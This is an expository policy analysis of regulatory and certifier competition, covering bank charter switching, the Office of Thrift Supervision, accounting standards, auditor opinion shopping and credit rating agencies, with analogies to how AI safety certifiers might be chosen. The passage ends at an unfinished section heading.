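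Ratings improved in both directions, but if state supervisors were simply more lenient than the OCC, banks that moved to the OCC should have received worse ones. Either supervisors were generous to newcomers, or each bank moved to whichever supervisor had a higher opinion of it. Sometimes the new supervisor knew less about the bank. Vineyard Bank returned to the OCC in 2006 with a rating of 2, and an OCC official later said the agency had been unaware of some steps earlier supervisors had taken to address the bank's problems. Silverton Bank kept its 2 when it moved to the OCC in 2007, although OCC examiners had noted significant weaknesses. Their first full examination was five months late, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, and they rated the bank 5. Both banks failed in 2009.

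In the financial crisis, banks that had recently switched charters failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years failed about three times as often by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, they failed about one and a half times as often. Rezende concludes that switchers were riskier than their ratings implied, not that switching made them fail.

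These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes in different periods. Suppose a more permissive supervisor lets a bank earn an extra $1 million a year for nine years, and in the tenth a recession turns the extra loans bad and costs the insurance fund $30 million. A study that stops in year nine will find higher profits and no added failures, as Rosen did, while one that includes year ten will find that the bank's rating was too good. Some of the extra profit may have come from better supervision, but neither study shows how much. Agarwal and colleagues add that examiners differed even when banks could not choose between them, so banks had a reason to prefer one over another.

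A permissive AI certifier could have an equally good record until a rare disaster exposed it.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Critics of supervisory competition usually cite the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It was the smallest of the federal bank supervisors and relied on fees from the thrifts it oversaw. Those fees rose with a thrift's assets, so losing a client like Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, would have cost the OTS a large part of its income.

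In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, became a thrift, which moved it from the supervision of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve to that of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC had been scrutinising its property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve had criticised option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages on which a borrower may pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grows. The next year, as Countrywide's loans were going bad, Bank of America bought it. Two other thrifts under the OTS failed in 2008, IndyMac in July and Washington Mutual in September. Washington Mutual's was the largest bank failure in American history, and it would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets.

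A congressional investigation blamed Washington Mutual's failure largely on late intervention and inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The FDIC, which insured the thrift's deposits and would have to pay if it failed, had only back-up authority over it. According to CSBS, an FDIC board policy severely limited that authority, and the OCC and the OTS had considerable influence over the policy. A second supervisor's checks are less useful when the supervisor being checked helps decide how extensive they will be.

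The Treasury's inspector general later reviewed failed institutions one by one. American Banker's *OCC Tightens Its Grip Following OTS Lapses* reports that 18 of 23 thrift reviews faulted the OTS, usually for taking too long to act formally on problems it had already found. Only one of 13 reviews of banks under the OCC mentioned slowness.

Defenders of the OTS point out that thrifts specialise in home loans, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor. In *Requiem for a Regulator* (2011), Donelson and Zaring looked for evidence that the agency had been lenient. Zaring recounts in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that shares in listed thrifts did only marginally worse, if at all, than shares in listed banks during 2008. Institutions that had switched into or out of thrift charters did no worse than others, though few had switched.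 But share prices measure investors' losses, while the main complaint about the OTS concerns losses to the insurance fund and the wider economy.

The mortgage explanation can explain why thrifts lost money, but not why their supervisor was slow to act on problems it had found. Some of the mortgage risk may also have come from supervisor shopping, since Countrywide joined the OTS after other supervisors had questioned its lending. Barzuza and Smith found a similar pattern in Nevada, where lax law attracted error-prone companies.

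Supervisory competition cannot explain the crisis as a whole. Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* notes that the British bank Northern Rock got into trouble in a country with a single supervisor. The OTS was also not the only lenient supervisor in the US. In November 2008 the OCC still rated Citigroup's ability to meet its cash needs at 3, although it was close to having to close the group's national banks. The head of the OCC explained that the rating took into account the expected effect of the government rescue then under discussion. Most plausibly, the OTS's leniency increased the losses at some thrifts in a crisis that would have happened anyway.

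Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. This removed one lenient option, but banks can still choose between state and national charters, and the OCC and the states still collect fees from the banks they supervise.

### Limits on switching

Federal supervisors had already acted to stop troubled banks from switching supervisors to avoid scrutiny. Their joint 2009 guidance says a supervisor should reject a bank that faces a serious enforcement action. If a bank's current supervisor has rated it 3 or worse, or plans to, the new supervisor should consult the FDIC and, where relevant, the Federal Reserve before accepting it. A bank that switches is supposed to keep its existing rating, which addresses the generous ratings for newcomers that Rezende's results suggest. Under the later Dodd-Frank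 Act, a bank under a formal order over a significant problem generally cannot change charters unless the new supervisor has a plan for dealing with the problem and the old one does not object.

Colonial Bank made the kind of move these limits are meant to prevent. The OCC rated it 2 in 2007 and was preparing to downgrade it in 2008 when the bank switched to a state charter. It failed the following year. Under the 2009 guidance, the planned downgrade would have required consultation.

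A bank can still avoid these limits by switching early. The switchers that failed so often after 2006 had ratings of 1 or 2, and banks with those ratings remain largely free to move. If a supervisor has only begun asking awkward questions, as the OCC had about Countrywide's appraisals, there may be no order or planned downgrade to trigger the limits. The limits work best when examiners record their doubts early, and the same would be true of rules on switching AI certifiers. But the limits can also trap a bank with an examiner who is wrong.

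Interest in switching may be growing again. In *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026), the banking lawyer Mark Kanaly says more banks are considering a change of charter now that regulation is lighter. He says they are mostly thinking about growth, such as mergers or expansion into new markets, and do not regard one supervisor as better than another. This is one lawyer's impression, and bankers planning to move to a more lenient supervisor would have good reason to say the same.

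## Companies choosing accounting standards and auditors

Accounting standards are the rules a company follows to calculate its profits, assets and debts. If a software company sells a three-year contract for $3 million, the standards determine whether it may report all the revenue at once or only $1 million a year. Managers know much more about the company than investors do and usually want it to look profitable, so investors need rules that managers cannot bend. An auditor checks whether the company's accounts follow the standards.

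American companies use US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes these rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Many other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The older international rules were called International Accounting Standards (IAS).

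A company may be able to change either its accounting standards or its auditor without changing the other, so researchers can study the two choices separately. By contrast, an American bank that changes its charter gets a new inspector and some new rules at the same time.

### The case for and against competing standards

Most countries require public companies to use a single set of accounting standards, as Sunder notes in *Standards for Corporate Financial Reporting*. *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete* (Sunder and Dye, 2001) sets out the arguments for and against letting each American company choose between the two sets of standards.

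One fear about letting companies choose their accounting standards is a race to the bottom, in which companies move towards whichever rules make them look best. The IASB might also dilute its standards to win acceptance in more countries, giving managers more room to manipulate earnings. Most people who read accounts do not understand the technical issues, so they might not notice that the standards had weakened. Accounts are also easier to compare when every company uses the same rules.

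On the other hand, a standard-setter with a monopoly is attractive to interest groups. If one captures it, every company has to follow the resulting rules, whereas companies could leave if there were a second standard-setter. Competition might also produce more efficient standards and let different kinds of company use rules that suit them. A company's choice could also inform investors, since picking the more demanding rules would show that it had little to hide.

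A signal works only if somebody knows which rules are stricter, so this last argument is hard to reconcile with the objection that most readers cannot follow the technical issues. But if enough analysts and fund managers know, the share price will reflect it, and small investors will benefit without reading a footnote. A hospital choosing between two certified AI models has no comparable price to go by.

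### Germany's New Market

In March 1997 the Frankfurt stock exchange opened the New Market, a segment for young, fast-growing companies. To be listed there, a company could publish its accounts under IAS or US GAAP, or use German rules and add a statement converting the results to one of those two standards. Leuz (2003), in *IAS Versus U.S. GAAP*, used this requirement to compare the two standards among companies that faced the same exchange rules.

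The comparison relies on share trading. Investors who suspect that others know more about a company quote worse prices to protect themselves. If buyers bid €99.50 for a share and sellers ask €100.50, the gap, or spread, is 1%. Better accounts should narrow the spread and increase trading.

An early version of the study, *IAS versus US GAAP* (Leuz, 2000), compared 40 companies using each standard in mid-1999. After adjusting for size, share price volatility and other differences, Leuz found no significant difference in spreads or trading. The test could detect a difference of more than about 10% in spreads (such as 1% against 0.9%) or 20% in trading. The published version also found no meaningful difference in how much analysts disagreed about future earnings.

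Leuz did find that spreads were about 20% lower for New Market companies than for companies of similar size that used German rules in another part of the exchange. However, the New Market also required quarterly reports and other disclosures, so the accounting standards may have caused only part of the difference.

Of the 90 companies in the full sample, 43 used US GAAP and 43 used IAS, so neither standard dominated. In a small survey that Leuz cites, half of the 18 companies that had chosen US GAAP mentioned an existing or planned American listing as a reason. Only two of the eight that had chosen IAS said they valued the discretion it gave them. Leuz tried to correct for such differences in motive, but could not rule out that they had affected the result. Many of the companies were also so new that investors may have judged the standards more by expectation than by experience.

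Companies on the New Market therefore had a choice without a visible race to the bottom, but only among options that the exchange had already screened. Similarly, a government could approve two demanding sets of AI tests and let each developer pick one.

But companies did not always follow the standard they had picked. Neither the exchange nor any other German body monitored whether they applied it properly, so only their auditors checked. *Compliance with Disclosure Requirements at Germany's New Market* (2003) examined 200 companies' accounts for the year 2000, with half the companies using each standard. The average company met 83.7% of the disclosure requirements, and the worst met 41.6%. Companies using IAS did significantly worse. IAS may have attracted less careful companies, but the gap could equally be due to company size and choice of auditor, since the IAS users in Leuz's sample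 were smaller and less likely to have one of the largest audit firms.

### A limited choice in the United States

Foreign companies that wanted to list their shares in the US once had to provide a reconciliation showing how their results would differ under US GAAP. Knowledge at Wharton's *Parlez Vous U.S. GAAP IAS Oh Never Mind* describes the dispute over this requirement. Supporters of US GAAP considered international accounting standards less demanding and too flexible. Finance chiefs of large European companies told the accounting firm KPMG that both sets of standards gave disclosure of similar quality and that the international ones cost less to apply.

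In 2007 the SEC decided to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a reconciliation to US accounting standards. Responding to the proposal in *A Perspective on the SEC's Proposal to Accept Financial Statements*, Moehrle, Jamal and colleagues noted that researchers had judged the quality of IFRS by several methods and criteria. Earlier research gave some reason to expect that investors would lose little from the change. Leuz reviewed this research and found little evidence that investors used reconciliations, although Harris and Muller found that the reconciliations contained some information relevant to share values.

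American companies did not get the same choice, so the decision is weak evidence of what they would do with one. The US did not move to IFRS either, but George Mason University's *Does the world need a ‘universal language’ of accounting?* (2025) reports that IFRS has become the most widely used set of standards, despite worries that it would be weaker without the US. The researchers it interviews think two competing systems may last better than a global monopoly, because a single standard-setter with so much influence would attract more conflict over its decisions. This is close to Sunder and Dye's argument about interest groups.

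Japan gives listed companies more choice, allowing them to use Japanese standards, IFRS, a Japanese modification of IFRS or, in some cases, US GAAP. But the most useful Japanese evidence for AI comes from a change in enforcement in 2005, before Japanese companies could use IFRS.

### Adopting a standard in name

Accounting standards leave a lot to judgement, so a company can adopt a stricter set and change its reporting very little. Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, tried to separate these "label" adopters of international standards from "serious" ones. They looked for changes around the time of the switch in a company's incentives to be open, its actual reporting, and its outside reporting environment.

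When companies adopted the standards voluntarily, on average it often became no easier to trade their shares and no cheaper for them to raise money. Serious adopters, however, gained on both measures, while label adopters did not. Daske and colleagues found much the same when adoption was compulsory.

As with Delaware charters, the gains may reflect which companies made the choice rather than the standards themselves. A company about to seek foreign investors might adopt IFRS, hire better accountants and start answering analysts' questions in the same year, and might have gained nearly as much under its old rules.

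### Gains from enforcement

The European Union made IFRS compulsory for listed companies from 2005, and many studies found that shares became easier to trade afterwards. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked whether the new standards were responsible. They surveyed securities regulators, accountants and academics to find out when 56 countries had substantially changed how they enforced accounting rules between 2001 and 2009. Typical changes were creating a new supervisory agency or having officials review companies' accounts without waiting for signs of trouble.

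Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK changed enforcement at about the time they introduced IFRS. Shares there became 18–23% easier to trade, which saved investors an average of $350,000 to $1.5 million a year per company. In countries that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement, there was little evidence of any benefit, even where regulators were already strong.

Christensen and colleagues used two other comparisons to separate the effects of the accounting standards from those of enforcement. Some companies had voluntarily adopted the international standards (IFRS) years before, so the new requirement changed little about their rules. Their shares still became easier to trade, but only in the European countries that had changed enforcement. In Japan, shares also became easier to trade after the 2005 change in enforcement, although the country had not moved to IFRS.

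The study's evidence that the standards were not the main cause is stronger than its evidence that enforcement was the cause. Countries that reform enforcement often make other changes too, such as to the regulation of auditors, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that these could have contributed. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, think the evidence, taken at face value, points to both enforcement and IFRS. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) returned to the debate in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, asking whether companies with the least-traded shares had gained more.

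Oxford Law Blogs (2016), summarising a research review, also reports consistent evidence that adopting IFRS attracts foreign investors and analysts. A widely recognised standard can therefore be useful even if it does not make accounts more reliable. An AI developer might choose a well-known test standard because customers abroad recognise it, whether or not anybody applies it strictly.

### Shopping for an auditor's opinion

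After an audit, the auditor issues an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. An unfavourable opinion can lower the company's share price and make it harder to borrow. In one type, the going-concern opinion, the auditor warns that the company may not survive. Managers who expect a bad opinion have a reason to replace the auditor with a more agreeable one, which is called opinion shopping.

Early American studies concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion did not work, because companies that switched after a bad opinion usually did no better with the new auditor. But these companies were often in serious trouble. If a failing company had a 90% chance of another bad opinion from its old auditor and a 70% chance from a new one, switching would cut its risk by 20 percentage points. Switching would still look useless, because most such companies would get a bad opinion from the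 new auditor too.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received bad audit opinions more often if those that switched auditors had stayed and those that stayed had switched. This method also counts it as opinion-shopping when a company stays with its auditor because any replacement would probably be tougher.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. American companies had to promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any disagreements or modified opinions in the previous two years, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Disclosure may have made opinion shopping less common in the US, but it did not stop it.

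Auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping came later in the reporting year than other dismissals. By then, managers could better predict the old auditor's opinion, and a new auditor would have less time to find problems.

Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. When they did, their independent members left more often. Lennox could not tell whether managers had pushed them out or they had resigned to avoid association with the decision, but either way the company lost the people who had objected. The same could happen if a developer's own board chose its AI certifier, since managers may be able to outlast the directors who insist on a strict one.

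A more favourable opinion after a switch can be accurate. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving from one office of their audit firm to another. According to Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, the companies switched more to get better information than to hide bad news, and they tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise. AI developers might also have good reasons to change certifiers, for instance if the first one does not understand a new type of model.

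### Competition between local auditors

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a serious error, the auditor must report a "material weakness" and give an adverse opinion. A less serious flaw is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports to managers and the audit committee without having to give an adverse opinion.

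The line between the two is a matter of judgement, so these opinions are more like AI safety certification than an ordinary check of the figures. An AI certifier that finds a way around a model's safeguards also has to decide whether the flaw is serious enough to refuse a certificate. Both the auditor and the certifier are judging whether something might go wrong later, so a lenient decision may never be exposed.

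In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016), Newton, Persellin and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,361 annual observations, from 2005 to 2011, of American companies that began the year with one of the four largest audit firms. They estimated each company's chance of an adverse opinion if it kept its auditor and if it hired a new one. Companies tended to make the choice that was less likely to bring an adverse opinion.

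They then measured local competition, partly by the gap in market share between an auditor and its closest rival. Shopping occurred mainly in the more competitive cities. Late dismissals were also relatively more common there and much more likely to be associated with shopping.

This happened even with well-known audit firms. Companies dismissed their auditor in 2.8% of the observations, but only 1.1% of the companies ended up with an auditor outside the four largest firms, so most of those that switched must have moved from one of these four to another.

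The study infers shopping from a statistical pattern, which could partly reflect differences between companies that the model does not measure. It also rests on only a little over 300 dismissals, and companies in competitive cities may differ from others in ways unrelated to auditors. Co-author Michael Wilkins nevertheless draws a general conclusion in a release from the American Accounting Association: "when audit firms are subject to greater competition, audit quality suffers." An earlier paper by the same group found that companies in competitive markets were more likely to correct their accounts later. Together the two papers make his conclusion plausible, but neither shows what would happen if a regulator added or removed a competitor.

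There is also evidence that some companies respond to a bad opinion by seeking a stricter auditor. Newton and colleagues cite research by Ettredge and others in which companies with adverse internal control opinions were more likely to dismiss their auditor and to choose a higher-quality replacement. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which applicants with a weak reputation choose a tough certifier to persuade sceptics. The same market can include companies that have fixed their problems and want investors to believe it, as well as companies that hope to keep their problems hidden.

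Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley, but most of their companies were large and profitable, and fewer than 1% received such an opinion. According to the American Accounting Association, a study of distressed American companies found that most did shop for opinions, which benefited managers but harmed auditors' independence and investors' interests. Companies seem to shop more when they have a real chance of getting a bad opinion. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) found that companies that switch auditors also shop for ones who will allow questionable accounting practices.

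Auditors can keep a client without lying, by looking less closely. Newton and colleagues report that the number of material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of reporting to 141 in 2011. Some of the fall was real improvement. But when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, re-checked audits over a three-year period, it found that in 15% of them the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* suggests that auditors may be slow to improve because clients may refuse to pay for better work, and because issuing more adverse opinions may get auditors dismissed more often.

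The same board proposed in 2011 requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and dropped the idea in 2013. Some critics feared that firms competing for the new business would promise favourable treatment. A former head of the audit firm Deloitte argued that companies could also disguise opinion shopping as a required change. Audit firms had an interest in opposing the rule, but the objection is reasonable as long as the company picks its next auditor.

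### Why choosing a certifier is riskier than choosing a standard

Anyone can read IAS and US GAAP and compare them line by line. The FASB did so and concluded that IAS was inferior, while Leuz used share trading to argue that the differences hardly mattered to New Market investors. They might both have been wrong, but they could examine the same two documents. Auditors are harder to compare because their strictness depends on thousands of decisions that outsiders never see.

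A standard-setter also cannot favour one company in private. If the IASB relaxes a rule to please a large company, it must do so publicly and for every company, and investors and rival companies can object. An auditor can please the same company by deciding that a material weakness is only a significant deficiency, without changing the rule or letting other clients know.

The regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose would lose much of this protection, because each private regulator would devise its own methods and apply them to the companies that pay it. Ball's certifiers would at least publish their standards, but they too would apply them to their own clients. A government could instead approve published test standards and let developers choose among them, while an agency chose who ran the tests. The accounting evidence supports that division better than it supports leaving both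 choices to the developer. Certifiers would have less incentive to invent tests, however, unless they could charge other certifiers for using them.

Even a choice among published standards would be riskier in AI than it was on the New Market. Leuz measured only how well the accounts served investors, whereas an AI standard also has to protect outsiders. Accountants had decades of experience with both sets of rules before Frankfurt offered companies the choice. An agency approving AI test standards today would have little comparable experience of which dangers each standard misses.

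## Credit rating agencies facing new competitors

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means the borrower has already missed a payment. Moody's, the third large agency, uses a similar scale. The most important line on the S&P and Fitch scale is between BBB−, the lowest "investment-grade" rating, and BB+, the highest "speculative" or junk rating.

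Like an auditor, a credit rating agency usually works for the company it rates. But researchers can check ratings against later defaults. Because new agencies have entered several markets, researchers can also compare ratings from before and after competition increased.

### How ratings acquired a legal benefit

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on railroad bonds that he sold to investors. Rating agencies later switched to charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) dates the switch to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Photocopiers probably contributed, since they let investors share one copy of a manual. Issuers had also come to need good ratings, because the law restricted who could buy bonds without them.

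In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and relied on "recognized rating manuals" to identify them. Insurance and pension regulators later used ratings too. In 1975 the SEC drew up a list of agencies whose ratings counted under its rules, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and other regulators adopted the list. Under these rules, a BBB− rating counted the same whichever listed agency issued it.

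The Canadian agency DBRS joined the list in 2003, which let researchers measure that legal benefit. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reports Kisgen and Strahan's finding that companies DBRS already rated higher than Moody's and S&P did could then borrow more cheaply, especially near the investment-grade line. Where DBRS's rating was the same or lower, borrowing costs did not change. If investors had simply come to trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have mattered too.

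Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, asked why companies with ratings from Moody's and S&P also bought one from Fitch. They found that the Fitch rating lowered the interest investors demanded only if Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade and Fitch rated it investment grade. The saving was about 0.4 percentage points, or $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. For comparison, S&P charged no more than $212,500 to rate most bonds of that size in 2008.

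The change in who paid seems to have affected ratings too. Moody's was already charging companies for corporate bond ratings when S&P began doing so in 1974. Jiang and others found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P made the change and similar afterwards. S&P's ratings rose most for weaker bonds and for large, frequent issuers.

For decades the SEC added few agencies to its list, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced it to the original three. These agencies rated Enron investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Congress partly blamed the lack of competition, and in 2006 it ordered the SEC to set up an open process for joining the list. By 2013 the list had ten agencies.

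### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch was a small agency until a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000 made it a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. But the growth varied by industry. In real estate, Fitch's average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

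Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether the two older agencies behaved differently where Fitch had gained more market share. They measured competition by Fitch's share of the ratings the three agencies issued in each industry and year, using about 1.1 million ratings in total.

About one company in five had a rating one notch (the smallest step on the scale) better where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher. The figure was one in nine after Becker and Milbourn allowed for each company's finances and other fixed traits. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which depend most on a good rating.

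Ratings became worse at predicting default, as well as higher. Where Fitch's share was 13%, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was 31%. Higher ratings would do little harm if everyone knew to discount them and they still ranked companies correctly.

These two figures don't isolate the effect of competition. Fitch's share grew over time, so they partly compare the late 1990s with the mid-2000s, when other things had also changed. After controlling for year, industry and company finances, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two thirds between the same two levels of competition. In the most demanding test, which allowed that predictive power to vary by year and industry, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. All of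 these tests rely on fewer than 200 defaults.

Certifier shopping does not explain the result, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the company pays. A company therefore cannot hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation in Strausz's model, in which an agency expecting less future business has less to lose by being lenient.

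Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding. They argue that an industry's characteristics can affect both Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and they find no relation between the two after controlling for such characteristics. For example, if an industry's profits became steadier and its companies started selling bonds to cautious insurers who like to see a third rating, Fitch's share and S&P's ratings would rise together without one causing the other.

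Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities of this kind and found that Fitch's share was not related to an industry's profits or to growth in its borrowing, though they accept that they could not check every possibility. Industry differences are a less convincing explanation for why ratings became worse at predicting default. Those differences would have to attract Fitch and also make defaults harder to foresee, but companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share.

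Evidence from other markets is also mixed. HKUST (2023) reports that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after a local rival gained American recognition. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did, although DBRS itself seems to have been lenient. At most, the evidence on corporate bonds suggests that an extra client-paid agency probably did not improve the quality of ratings and may have reduced it.

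### Shopping and catering in structured debt

The worst failures before the 2008 financial crisis involved more complicated products, such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, an investment bank pools loans or bonds worth, say, $1 billion and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first from the money that comes in. If it is worth $750 million, its owners lose nothing until the pool has lost $250 million. Rating agencies estimate how large this tranche can be and still deserve an AAA rating. The bank wants it to be as large as possible, because buyers of AAA debt accept low interest.

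In 2007 about 60% of structured products had AAA ratings, compared with 1% of corporate bonds. Of the CDO tranches from 2005 to 2007 that S&P had rated AAA, 90% had lost that rating by mid-2009, and 80% had fallen to junk.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares two explanations of how banks get favorable ratings. Under shopping, agencies apply their standards honestly and banks publish only the ratings they like. Under catering, agencies loosen their standards to win business. If agencies were honest, a deal rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a deal with only one AAA, because the bank with one had presumably failed to get the other. If agencies were catering, the second AAA would be little evidence that a deal was safer.

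Investors acted as if the agencies were honest. They demanded 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals with only one of the two ratings. On a tranche of average size, having both was worth about $1.5 million to the bank, roughly three times the fee. But among 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, the odds of default for deals with one rating were only 37% of those for deals with both, after adjusting for the year, the type of assets and the interest investors had demanded. Only about a tenth of the deals had one rating, though, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured.

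The stronger evidence comes from the agencies' own models, which Griffin and colleagues examined for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. These differences were enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet in the wider sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too.

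Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their models. If Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved one 7% larger than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's approved one 3.5% larger than its model supported. The agencies might have had good reasons for these adjustments, such as information that the models left out. But CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more, and the agency that had originally seen more risk in a deal tended to downgrade it more than the other agency did.

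Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that after he refused one questionable deal, the bank went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings it wanted. Banks could also pay a small fee to cancel a contract and keep an unwelcome rating secret.

In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found instead that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks shopped for ratings. Griffin and colleagues point out that this study's data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and that it covers the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves. Shopping and catering are also connected, since agencies cater to banks that can shop elsewhere. If AI developers had to obtain two certificates, a second certifier might add little protection if it knew what the first was likely to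 decide and wanted the developer's next contract.

### Commercial mortgages after the crisis

Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that the agencies that entered structured finance after 2008 gave higher ratings than the established ones. They did so even though an agency then had unusually good reasons to compete on strictness. The established agencies had very poor reputations, and inflating ratings would have brought in little extra income because there was little new business to win. Flynn and Ghent also report suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the entrants' share grew.

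Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, used an error at S&P to study how a rating agency wins back clients. The error involved securities that banks make by pooling mortgages on commercial property. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P found that its reports on one type, called "fusion" deals, described a different calculation from the one it had used to produce the ratings. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a large deal, which then collapsed. For more than a year, nobody hired S&P to rate fusion deals.

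S&P published new criteria in 2012, which some investors criticised as lenient, and gradually regained business. Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. S&P had not been more generous than the other two before the error, but afterwards its ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher. The gap was larger for big deals and for banks that issued many securities. There was no gap for other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had kept its clients, so a general change in S&P's view of property probably didn't cause it.

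This is a single episode, and the effect is modest, equivalent to one extra notch for between one and three tranches in ten. But losing clients seems to have made S&P more lenient. An AI certifier that found a fault in its tests just before a developer's launch would likewise have a commercial incentive to say nothing, because it could lose that client and others if it withdrew the certificate.

The SEC later brought a case against S&P over its conduct in 2012. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reported that S&P returned to this market at the start of 2016 after a year-long ban, and that investors feared an "arms race" among agencies that would let banks loosen their lending standards.

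### Entrants that raised standards

In two other markets, new competition seems to have made ratings stricter. One is the market for insurer ratings, which indicate whether an insurer is likely to be able to pay its claims. A.M. Best once had a monopoly in this market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered, it set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that bought a second rating from S&P were stronger than the average for their A.M. Best category.

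Suppose, using illustrative percentages, that A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer with a chance of failure between 1% and 3%. An insurer at 1% then looks no safer to customers than one at 3%. If S&P offers an A only to insurers below 2%, the strongest insurers have a reason to pay for it because weaker rivals cannot get it. S&P has a reason to stay strict because a more lenient A would be worth less to those insurers. Something similar happens in Lizzeri's model, where owners of the best products leave a certifier that passes everyone.

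The insurers paid for these ratings, so a newcomer does not always compete through leniency when clients pay. But the finding covers only the newcomer's standards and does not show that A.M. Best tightened its own. S&P also had a reputation from other markets, whereas a new AI certifier would have to persuade customers that its certificate was harder to get. And insurers could keep their A.M. Best ratings while trying for one from S&P, so a disappointing result hurt them less than failing its only safety check would hurt an AI developer.

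The other case involves Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company fell and followed market measures of risk more closely. Share and bond prices also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, which suggests investors found the changes more informative. An earlier version of the study found that ratings improved most for companies that were hard for outsiders to assess.

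Egan-Jones loses no fee from a company by giving it a low rating. If it rates a company BB while S&P rates it BBB, investors can ask S&P to explain the difference without waiting to see whether the company defaults. Egan-Jones's ratings are therefore a form of re-checking. Egan-Jones chooses which companies to cover, though, and if it started with companies that worried its subscribers, S&P might have downgraded some of them even without Egan-Jones's ratings.

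Agencies that charge investors have also struggled to keep that business model. White notes that in 2010 Kroll and Morningstar each bought a small agency that charged investors and then moved towards charging issuers. Investors can benefit from an honest rating without subscribing, for example when it leads S&P to correct its own rating, so many will let others pay.

### Why the results differ

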